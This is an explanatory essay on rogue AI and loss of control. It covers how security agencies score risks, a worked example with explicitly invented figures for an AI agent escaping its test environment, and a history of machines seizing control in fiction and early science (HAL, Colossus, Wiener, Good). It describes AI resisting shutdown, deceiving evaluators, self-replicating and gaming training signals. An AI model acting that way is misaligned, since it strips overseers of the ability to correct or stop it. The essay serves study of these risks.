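# Rogue AI in fiction and how security professionals have received the threat

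## What a rogue AI is, and how security agencies assess threats

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence system that pursues goals its operators did not authorise and evades or resists their attempts to correct it. Writers have imagined such machines since the nineteenth century, and several founders of computing, including Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, expressed serious concern about them. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, spoke publicly of AI systems that might one day evade human control, but said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". The House of Lords Library quoted him in a briefing for a debate in January 2026.

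People use the phrase "rogue AI" loosely, for faulty chatbots as well as killer robots. The definition above is stricter, requiring both unauthorised ends and resistance to correction. Most AI failures do not meet both conditions.

In adversarial misuse, people use AI as a tool to do harm. When a hostile state has a model write malware, the model does what its user asked, and the threat is the state. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) mentions AI as a tool that makes cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It may kill people its commander never saw, but if it works as intended, it is still carrying out the commander's order. In an ordinary malfunction, an AI assistant might delete the wrong files, which nobody wanted, but it does nothing to stop the operator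 from fixing the error.

Someone could instruct a capable system to fight off all interference and ignore any later instructions, including their own. This borderline case begins as misuse but ends as a rogue AI, because even the person who gave the order can no longer control the system.

A rogue AI might develop from misalignment, which is AI behaviour that conflicts with what the developers or users intended. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote for the governments behind the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes two ways misalignment can arise. In goal misspecification, the training signal rewards the wrong thing. In one study, researchers trained a system to summarise texts using feedback from people short of time. Its summaries became more convincing but not more accurate, and they included fake quotations that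 the raters thought were real. In goal misgeneralisation, the training signal is correct but the system learns the wrong thing from it. Researchers rewarded a game-playing system for picking up a coin that was always in the same place. The system learned to go to that place, and it ignored the coin when they moved it. Neither system was rogue, and nor was an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user, since the chatbot couldn't stop its developer from changing it.

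### Passive and active loss of control

Officials mostly avoid the word "rogue" and speak of loss of control. The 2025 report distinguishes a passive and an active form. Loss of control is passive when people stop exercising oversight, either because they hand important decisions to systems that are too opaque or too fast to check, or because they trust the systems so much that they no longer try. Part of the evidence comes from research on automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without scrutiny. Competition adds to the pressure to delegate, because a company or government that delegates more may get ahead of one that keeps checking. Loss of control is active when the system itself undermines human control, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. The active form can be intentional, if somebody designed or told the system to behave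 that way, or unintentional, if misalignment produced the behaviour.

The term "rogue AI" applies only to the active form of loss of control. If a ministry lets software decide benefit claims until nobody on the staff can overrule it, the ministry has lost control even though no AI has gone rogue.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) kept the distinction but moved it to a footnote, limited its chapter on loss of control to the active form, and covered part of the passive form under risks to human autonomy. It also made the definition stricter, replacing "no clear path to regaining control" in the 2025 edition with a requirement that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition named two main factors, whether systems will have the necessary capabilities and whether they will use them. The 2026 edition adds the deployment environment,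 meaning how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do.

Whether an incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Suppose an AI agent escapes its test environment and engineers shut it down within the hour. The agent was briefly rogue, but under the 2026 definition nobody lost control in the relevant sense. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower threshold. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies safety engineering to the subject, quotes the Code as covering risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A regulator in Brussels could plausibly count the incident as a case of this risk, even if a reader of the international report might not.

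### Who counts as a security professional

The term "security professionals" covers people who work or have worked in intelligence, the military, defence advice, national security policy or cybersecurity. Their jobs train them to focus on different things. Intelligence analysts judge what an adversary is able and likely to do, and leave the response to others. Military officers plan and command that response, so they care a good deal about whether a machine will follow orders. Defence scientists and outside advisers tell governments what a technology can do now and might do later. Policy officials divide money and attention among very different dangers.

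Cybersecurity specialists have less need than other security professionals to know who is attacking, because an engineer can fix a weakness in a network without a theory of the intruder's motives. A rogue AI is therefore a less foreign idea to them than to an analyst who has spent a career studying governments.

### How analysts make a threat assessment

A threat assessment is a structured judgement of who or what could cause harm, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Analysts traditionally look for both capability and intent in an adversary, and only an adversary with both is a threat in the full sense. An ally with a large arsenal could attack but has no intent to, while a small extremist group may have the intent but lack the means.

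Britain publishes more of its risk assessment method than most countries do. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment, and the method behind these registers is roughly as follows.

For each risk, the responsible department first writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. Under government guidance in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), departments should base this scenario on information such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. Using a reasonable worst case for every risk keeps officials from comparing the best case of one with the worst case of another. The rating also depends on how they define the scenario. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, noted that one edition grouped all cyber attacks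 on infrastructure together as "moderate" in impact, while rating a separate scenario, total failure of the electricity grid, "catastrophic".

The next step is to estimate likelihood. For accidents and natural hazards, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, departments use data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the chance of the scenario occurring within five years. For malicious risks they look only two years ahead, because such threats change faster, and they weigh the attacker's intent against its capability and the target's vulnerability. Both methods produce a percentage, so a flood and a terrorist attack can appear on the same chart.

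Analysts also express probabilities in words, and the UK and US governments have each defined what those words mean. The British scale is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment's yardstick, given here as it appears in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025). The American scale comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the analytic standard for US intelligence agencies.

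| British term | Range | American term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 5–25% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic probability | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

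US agencies call an event with a 40% chance "unlikely", while British agencies call it a "realistic probability". The British scale also leaves gaps between its probability ranges, which the American scale does not.

The register then turns the percentage into a score from 1 to 5. Below 0.2% scores 1, 0.2% to 1% scores 2, 1% to 5% scores 3, 5% to 25% scores 4, and anything higher scores 5. Everything from "unlikely" to "almost certain" therefore scores 5, and "remote chance" covers scores 1 to 3. That suits a document about rare disasters, where the difference between one chance in a thousand and one in thirty matters more than the difference between likely and very likely.

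Departments score the scenario's impact on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and security, and combine these into one number. They attach a confidence rating to both the impact and likelihood scores, based on the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind it, and outside experts challenge the result. Confidence is separate from likelihood, so an analyst can call an event improbable with high confidence, or with low confidence if the evidence is thin.

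Assessments go out of date, so analysts also draw up warning indicators, which are observable events they would expect to see early if the scenario were under way. Choosing them in advance makes it harder to bend later evidence to fit a favourite view. Indicators of a coming invasion might include cancelled military leave and field hospitals near the border. For loss of control, the nearest equivalent is Bengio and colleagues' list of capabilities, which includes deception, evasion of oversight and autonomous replication. Most leading developers now test new models for some of these capabilities, but there is less agreement about which results should raise an alarm. The House of Lords Library reports that RAND, an American research organisation, was still urging governments in July 2025 to agree a shared definition and criteria for detection.

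The responsible bodies also disagree on how much monitoring the risk deserves. South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review that describes this split, finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios but considers that enough reason to keep monitoring the capabilities they would require.

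### A worked comparison: a data theft and an escape

Suppose that a British analyst, in the spring of 2026, has two scenarios to score for the same AI company over the same two years. In the first, a hostile state steals the company's research data. In the second, one of the company's own AI agents breaks out of its test environment, a sealed set of computers where staff try out new models, and copies itself to machines the company does not control. **All the figures in this example are invented.**

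The theft goes through the method without much trouble. The state has said that it wants to lead in AI, and its agencies have robbed similar firms, so the analyst puts the chance of a serious attempt at 80%. That is intent. If the state tries, there is a 50% chance that it can mount an operation good enough to test the company's defences, and a 30% chance that those defences then fail. The Cabinet Office describes weighing the three parameters together; multiplying them is the simplest way to do it:

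0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12

A 12% chance is "highly unlikely" on the British scale and scores 4. The analyst gives the impact a 3, for "moderate". These invented scores are close to real ones. The 2026 register gives new cyber-attack scenarios a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. If the company repairs its network and the chance of its defences failing drops to 10%, the likelihood falls to 4% and the likelihood score to 3, even though the state's intentions haven't changed.

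The assessment of the escape also starts well. The agent's capability is, if anything, easier to measure than a foreign agency's, because the company can test the agent directly. Evaluators build a copy of the test environment with a known flaw and tell the agent to get out, and it succeeds in 20% of trials. Engineers estimate a 30% chance that the real environment has a flaw of that kind.

Analysts also assess intent, but for a rogue AI they have no published strategy, intercepted order or earlier campaign to use as evidence. McCallum acknowledged that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but thought it reckless to ignore the harm it could do. Bengio and colleagues propose assessing propensity instead, meaning a system's tendency to use a capability in harmful ways. An observer can in principle measure this without settling whether the system wants anything.

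Propensity behaves differently from intent in the arithmetic. A state makes a decision and then acts on it. An AI agent runs thousands of times, and each run is another occasion on which it might attempt an escape. If the company runs the agent 10,000 times in two years, and *p* is the chance of an attempt in any one run, then the chance of at least one escape is

0.3 × [1 − (1 − 0.2*p*)^10,000]

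This treats the runs as independent of one another, which is generous. The result depends almost entirely on the number nobody has:

| Invented propensity per run (*p*) | Chance of an escape in two years | Register score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.06% | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.6% | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.4% | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 5 |

Testing narrows this less than one might hope. An agent with the worst propensity in the table would still have a 37% chance of getting through a thousand test runs without a single attempt. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as outside them, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. (Spies deceive too, of course. But a counter-intelligence officer has a long history of spies to learn from.)

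Some researchers would supply the missing estimate of propensity by argument. Almost any goal is harder to achieve under an overseer who might interfere, so a sufficiently capable system with almost any wrong goal has a reason to avoid oversight. For example, a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it if somebody switches it off. Mathematical models support this intuition, but the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 points out that some of the main ones falsely assume that every way a system could generalise from its training is equally likely. The argument gives analysts a reason to expect a propensity above zero in capable systems with wrong goals, but no way to choose a row of the table.

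The analyst could instead treat the escape as an accident. Both editions of the international report would support that, since they class loss of control among malfunctions. Assessing an accident doesn't require judging intent, but it does require data. A flood modeller has decades of river levels. In the spring of 2026 the analyst had laboratory demonstrations, including one in which a model copied to new servers what researchers had told it were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Bengio and colleagues had also judged that February that current models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication. The analyst could not calculate a frequency from either. The break-ins by AI agents that came to light that summer gave analysts real cases to study, but a few cases, from models that their developers replace within months, make a poor base rate for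 the next model.

Impact is no easier to assess. A reasonable worst case leaves out highly unlikely variations, so the analyst must know which outcomes are highly unlikely before writing the scenario. For a data theft, common sense is enough to judge this. For an escape, some experts take human extinction seriously and others consider it implausible. According to the 2025 report, computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet. Analysts following the same instructions will therefore describe either a catastrophe or an expensive nuisance, depending on which experts they side with.

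The British government has so far put AI in a different category, chronic risk. When asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government kept that classification in its July 2026 guide, which defines chronic risks as continuous challenges that wear a country down over years and sets out a separate method for assessing them. That definition fits passive loss of control rather well, but an agent escaping its test environment looks much more like the guide's other category, acute risk, which covers discrete events that call for an emergency response.

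## Machines that take control in fiction and in the first scientific warnings, 1863–1968

The earliest stories of machines taking control are about what officials now call passive loss of control, in which people hand over more and more control until they can't take it back. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on machines and evolution in the nineteenth century, the writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who had recently got hold of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler traced machinery's progress from the lever and the pulley to his own day and concluded that people were breeding their own successors.

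Butler's machines gain control without wanting it. Manufacturers compete to build better machines, and each improvement makes people a little more dependent on them. Eventually machines treat humans roughly as humans treat horses and dogs, which are useful and quite well looked after. Butler proposed destroying every machine at once, and added that anyone who called this impossible only proved that the servitude had already begun. It is unclear how much of this he meant as a joke.

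Butler developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator finds a country that has outlawed modern machinery. Centuries earlier, a professor there had persuaded people that machines would supplant them. After a civil war, they destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, an early survey of computers in science fiction, traces the theme of machines that become conscious and turn on their makers to this book. The professor discusses machine consciousness, but he worries at least as much about people's dependence on machines, and reckons that humanity would be extinct in six weeks if all machines vanished overnight.

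In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground cells, and a single Machine supplies their air, food, medicine and conversation. It has no purpose beyond running. Its users each know one small part of it, so nobody understands the whole, and they come to treat its instruction manual as a holy book. When the repair apparatus breaks down, nobody can fix it. People get used to the bad air and dim light, and then the Machine stops and they die.

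Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", begins with the same dependence and ends in revolt. His robots are manufactured workers of artificial flesh. According to the essay *Robot Makes Free*, each does the work of two and a half people and lasts twenty years; companies and governments order them by the hundred thousand until nobody needs human labour and the birth rate collapses. At first the robots want nothing and go to the stamping mill without protest when the factory scraps them, though a few have fits of teeth-gnashing. Then one of the factory's scientists secretly makes some of them more like people, while governments arm others and send them to war. The altered robots want to be masters, and they organise a worldwide rising that kills every human but one.

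### Machines that follow their instructions

Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which robots destroyed their makers. He called the fear behind these stories the "Frankenstein complex". He argued, as an engineer might, that people put hilts on knives and banisters on stairs, so they would build safeguards into robots too. His safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, first set out in full in the story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws.

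Asimov's robots want to follow these laws, and most of the plots are about what happens when they do. In "Runaround" an engineer on Mercury casually orders an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. The robot has an unusually strong drive to protect itself, so it circles the pool for hours at the distance where that drive and the weak order cancel out. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947) the staff of a research base have weakened the first law in a few robots for their own convenience. An irritated scientist tells one of these to get lost, and it obeys by hiding among sixty-two identical machines and lying about which one it is. When the psychologist Susan Calvin calls for all of them to be destroyed, a colleague repeats Asimov's own complaint and tells her she is showing a Frankenstein complex. The colleague is proved wrong when the robot later tries to attack her.

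In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) the safeguard is the whole problem. An inventor called Sledge, horrified by a war fought with weapons he had made possible, builds humanoid robots with one directive: to serve and obey, and guard men from harm. The robots want exactly that. They forbid driving, sport and kitchen knives, and they operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Sledge can't stop them because he protected their central computer against all human interference, including his own. (The previous section's borderline case, a person who orders a system to ignore all later orders, is Sledge's mistake.)

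Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) came four years after his *Dr. Strangelove*, which featured an automatic doomsday device. In *2001*, the computer HAL 9000 runs the spaceship *Discovery*. HAL reports a fault in an antenna part, but the two astronauts who are awake find nothing wrong with it. They shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, which reads their lips through the window. HAL kills one of them and three crew members in hibernation, then refuses to let the other astronaut back into the ship, telling him the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. He gets in through an airlock and disconnects HAL.

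HAL wants to complete the mission, and it can't do that if somebody switches it off. Of all these machines, it best fits the strict definition of a rogue AI, because nobody authorised the killings and it resists correction to the end. The film never fully explains why HAL goes wrong. In the novel of the same name, Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the script with Kubrick, attributes it to an order from HAL's controllers to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew, which conflicted with its commitment to reporting accurately.

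### Turing's broadcast and Wiener's folk tales

Scientists had been making a similar case for some years before HAL appeared on screen. The best known of them had done codebreaking or weapons work in the Second World War. Alan Turing, who had broken German codes at Bletchley Park, gave a talk around 1951 on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme. The regular panellists included two of his Bletchley colleagues, Max Newman and Peter Hilton, according to *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, an introduction to the text of the talk.

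Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* questioned the common belief that you can't make a machine think for you. He proposed a machine that learns from experience, with a teacher who presses one key for pleasure and another for pain. Pleasure would tend to fix the machine's current character, and pain would tend to disrupt it. He discussed the consequences only at the end. He thought such machines would soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*. He did not say what goals the machines would have, and he suggested no safeguard.

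Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied much of what Turing had left out. Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, traces cybernetics, Wiener's science of feedback and control, to his wartime work on a new anti-aircraft gun. In December 1959 Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began by rejecting the popular belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them. He complained that many people had dismissed Butler's prediction because of that belief.

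Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts). The simplest kind of game-playing machine gives fixed weights to things like the number of pieces and their mobility, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning machine stops from time to time to review past games, and changes the weights to those that would have best fitted the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, he reported, the checkers program could beat the person who had programmed it, and to that extent it had escaped its maker's control.

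Speed made this dangerous. Wiener accepted that people might in principle be able to understand any machine they built, but they might not do so until long after it had finished its task. An off switch was not enough either, because the operators of a very fast machine may not know until too late that they should stop it. They are like a patient with ataxia, who may have perfectly good muscles but still fall over because the brain gets no signal about where the limbs are.

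Wiener then applied the argument to nuclear war, where he thought it quite likely that militaries would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably kill everyone. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but sacrificed national survival. Researchers now call this kind of error goal misspecification.

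Wiener explained the danger to general readers through stories in which magic takes people literally. The sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't make it stop. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as consolation money when a factory machine kills his son. Wiener added an industrial version, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output that bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. He also cited the genie in the *Arabian Nights* who has vowed to kill whoever frees him, but this example fits poorly because the genie intends harm and isn't taking anyone literally. The other stories make the case better because they don't depend on malice. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they can't interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation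 of it".

### Samuel's rebuttal

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, objected in a reply published in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In extracts on Today in Science History's page *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, apart from occasional malfunctions, puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are those of its programmer, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from these by following the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion. The press welcomed this view, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper page from that year with the headline "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World".

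Samuel was right to object to Wiener's comparison of computers to a genie, because computers are not magic. But Wiener's main argument doesn't require a machine to have a will. A war machine instructed to win on points could do so at the expense of the country's survival.

The weak point in Samuel's reply is the phrase "subsidiary intentions", because a programmer can write a rule without foreseeing everything that follows from it. If the war machine gives up the capital to gain points elsewhere, that is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, and it is also exactly what Wiener feared. Samuel's own program changed its weights by a method he had written, so in one sense nothing came out that he hadn't put in, but it still played better than he did. Samuel's argument about where a machine's behaviour comes from doesn't answer Wiener's concern about whether anyone can predict it in time.

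Samuel's position is even harder to defend for modern systems, because their developers train them on examples and write few of the rules themselves. The game-playing system in the previous section learned to head for the place where the coin usually was, though nobody told it to. Samuel could correctly answer that people still created the training method, but that would not help the operator much. He also offered only two alternatives to his view, magic and an illusory human will. A third is that the brain is itself a physical mechanism, so a machine could in principle have a will in whatever sense people have one.

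Samuel did not change his mind. In 1981 P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, asked him to comment on an older, more hopeful paper by Wiener. Samuel (1981) wrote in his drafts that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified". He also accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings. He had a point, since no learning machine had yet done anything like what Wiener described. But this was weak evidence about the future, because Wiener had set no date and was describing machines much faster and more capable than those of 1981. Samuel expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had once thought beyond them, and guessed that this would only have worried Wiener more.

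Wiener and Samuel were closer on the question of blame than Samuel acknowledged. Wiener once told an interviewer that if machines got the better of people too lazy or cowardly to make their own decisions, it would be suicide, not assassination.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, a British mathematician, had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime codebreaking team, according to a book extract on Bookmate. He published a first version of his argument three years before the famous one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, but human forms took only a million of those years. The step from lizard to baby should therefore be comparatively easy, and the step from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton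 easier still. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

Good was cheerful about most of this, but he saw a danger that rival machines might come into conflict, so he wanted there eventually to be only one, under United Nations control. If the first two were American and Russian, he suggested, they might meet at a summit conference and decide to join together. He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead.

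The better-known version is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so Good was recommending the thing he warned about. The argument, which organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* reproduces in part, goes as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
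2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

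Only part of this argument, which Gizmodo calls a "simple and elegant proof", is a proof. The third step follows from the first two, if anyone can build such a machine. The fourth also requires each round of improvement to make the next one easy enough for the process to keep going. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns will fit into two years. If each takes twice as long, the tenth alone will take 512 years. The size of the gains also matters. A machine that improves by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, never gets more than about 21% better than it was at the start. In 1962 Good had considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling and thought it "odds on" that it did not, a judgment of probability that the word "unquestionably" obscures.

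The fifth step contains the warning. Good's plan is to ask the machine how to control it, which works only if the machine is already docile. A machine that wasn't docile could give a false answer, and its owners couldn't check it. Good did not explain how to make the machine docile. He remarked that people seldom raised the point outside science fiction, and that it was "sometimes worthwhile" to take science fiction seriously. Nick Bostrom made the problem the main subject of *Superintelligence* (2014).

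After the war, Good returned to codebreaking at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and he still had ties to codebreaking when he wrote the paper. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post, quotes his acknowledgements, in which he dates the first draft to April 1963 and thanks a typist at "IDA", the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American organisation that did codebreaking research for the government. According to *I. J. Good*, on the website You On AI Field Guide, which is not an especially strong source, he also advised Kubrick on supercomputers for *2001*. It is unclear whether he influenced HAL's behaviour. HAL does not redesign itself, and its failure looks more like one of Wiener's examples than one of Good's.

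### What the security agencies made of it

No known public document shows that a security agency assessed these warnings at the time. Agencies keep much of their work secret, so an unreleased assessment may exist. The closest public document is a paper by Howard Campaigne, who was chief of research at the US National Security Agency from 1957 to 1970, according to the NSA's *Growing Up with Computers*. The agency intercepts and decodes foreign communications, and was an early and heavy user of computers. Campaigne had been a wartime codebreaker, and *Oral History Interview* (Farley, 1983) mentions a short tour at Bletchley Park.

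Campaigne read *Time Is* to a conference in September 1964, and the agency printed it in its technical journal the following winter. He opened with a folk tale, of the sort Wiener had used near the end of his article. The medieval friar Roger Bacon spends seven years building a talking brass head, as part of a plan to wall England with brass, and then falls asleep. His assistant ignores what the head says, and it smashes itself on the floor. Campaigne used the tale to joke about late defence projects, though Wiener might have used it as a warning. Campaigne's serious point was that an intelligent machine is useless if it can't communicate with people.

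He wrote that if there is no limit to what machines can learn, people will never need to invent anything else, and he credited Good with the point. He left out Good's condition that the machine be docile, though he may never have seen it, because Good's paper was not yet in print. Ptak (2011), a bookseller who posted the article online, was struck that its bibliography is as long as the article itself. The bibliography lists a May 1963 draft by Good on building an ultraintelligent machine, Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and two of Samuel's publications on checkers. It does not include Wiener or Samuel's reply to him.

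Campaigne did not discuss loss of control. He thought that if people could build a thinking machine then they must, as "a matter of self-respect", just as they had to climb Everest. This was his own opinion and not the agency's, but it counts against the idea that codebreaking made people wary of intelligent machines, because he had much the same background as Turing and Good and was keen to build one. Much early computing took place in wartime codebreaking and gunnery, so it is not surprising that the first people to think hard about intelligent machines had done that kind of work.

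An agency that looked for capability before calling something a threat would also have found almost nothing to assess. Campaigne reported that machines could search, match patterns and learn in simple ways, but he knew of no demonstration of induction, the ability to reason from a sample to a general rule. The agency's staff still doubted the field a decade later. In July 1975 its in-house magazine, Cryptolog, reviewed *What Computers Can't Do*, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and the reviewer urged readers to take seriously the possibility that artificial intelligence would not work.

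## Films about nuclear command computers and the official response, 1964–1991

In the 1960s writers began to put machines in charge of nuclear weapons, where Wiener had expected them to do the most harm. Two films on the subject came out in 1964. In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove*, a deranged American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union, and the Soviet ambassador then reveals that his country has built a doomsday machine, which will cover the Earth in radioactive fallout if a nuclear bomb hits Soviet territory or anyone tries to switch it off. Its builders made it automatic so that no enemy could hope they would decide not to retaliate. But they had not yet announced it, so it did not deter the attack, and one bomber gets through.

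In Sidney Lumet's *Fail Safe*, an electronic fault sends an attack order to a group of American bombers while Soviet jamming blocks their radios. By the time the jamming stops, the crews are under orders to ignore any voice on the radio, because the enemy could imitate it. They ignore the president, and the lead pilot ignores his wife. They destroy Moscow, and the president has New York bombed to convince the Soviets that the attack was an accident.

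Neither film contains a rogue AI in the strict sense. The doomsday machine shuts out its makers because they designed it to, and in *Fail Safe* the well-trained crews are the ones who resist correction. Both films carry a notice giving the US Air Force's position that its safeguards would prevent even these lesser failures.

The machine in *Colossus* (1966), a novel by the former Royal Navy officer D. F. Jones, does fit the definition. In the 1970 film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the US government gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can interfere with it. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian, and the two machines develop a language that their makers can't follow. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus's designer then tries to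 disarm the warheads under cover of routine maintenance. Colossus notices, detonates two of them in their silos, and announces that it will run the world, pointing out that it is preventing war, as it was built to do. Like HAL two years earlier, it pursues its assigned goal by unauthorised means.

### The false alarms and Perimeter

Real warning computers also failed, though not like Colossus. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. Test data simulating an attack had entered the live warning system.

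On 3 June 1980 the displays showed incoming missiles again, in numbers that kept changing and made little sense. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that there was no attack. The same thing happened three days later. A faulty chip had been putting the digit 2 into messages where there should have been a zero. The chip cost 46 cents, according to Rogoway's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*.

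Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated these alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. They concluded in October 1980 that the system as a whole had worked, because people had recognised the machines' errors and prevented anything irrevocable.

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre south of Moscow when a satellite system indicated one American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

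In all these cases a person had time to doubt the machine, but commanders had good reasons to want less delay. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about ten minutes, and a surprise attack might kill everyone with the authority to reply. The Soviet Union's answer to that fear was Perimeter, which entered service in 1985 and which some people call the "Dead Hand". David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes roughly how it was meant to work:

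1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. The system checks for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and for a loss of contact with the General Staff.
3. If it finds both, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
4. If these officers decide to act, they fire command rockets, which fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

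Accounts differ on how much of Perimeter was automatic. According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a version with no human operators and rejected it. Perimeter also gave a leader less reason to launch on a warning that might be false, because he knew that retaliation would follow even after his death. But the Soviet government kept the system secret, and Western readers learned of it only in 1993, so, like the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, it could hardly deter anybody.

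### How *WarGames* got its plot

*WarGames*, which opened on 3 June 1983, begins with a drill in which many missile officers refuse to turn their keys, so NORAD's engineers replace them with a computer, against the wishes of the commanding general. David Lightman, a teenager looking for unreleased video games, finds the computer's telephone number, works out the password and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer shows NORAD's staff a Soviet attack that isn't happening. Lightman hangs up, but the computer keeps playing and starts searching for the real launch codes so it can win. The staff are afraid to unplug it, because the computers in the silos would interpret the shutdown as the destruction of headquarters and launch their missiles. Lightman gets NORAD's computer to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner.

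The computer is close to the war machine Wiener had warned about in 1960.

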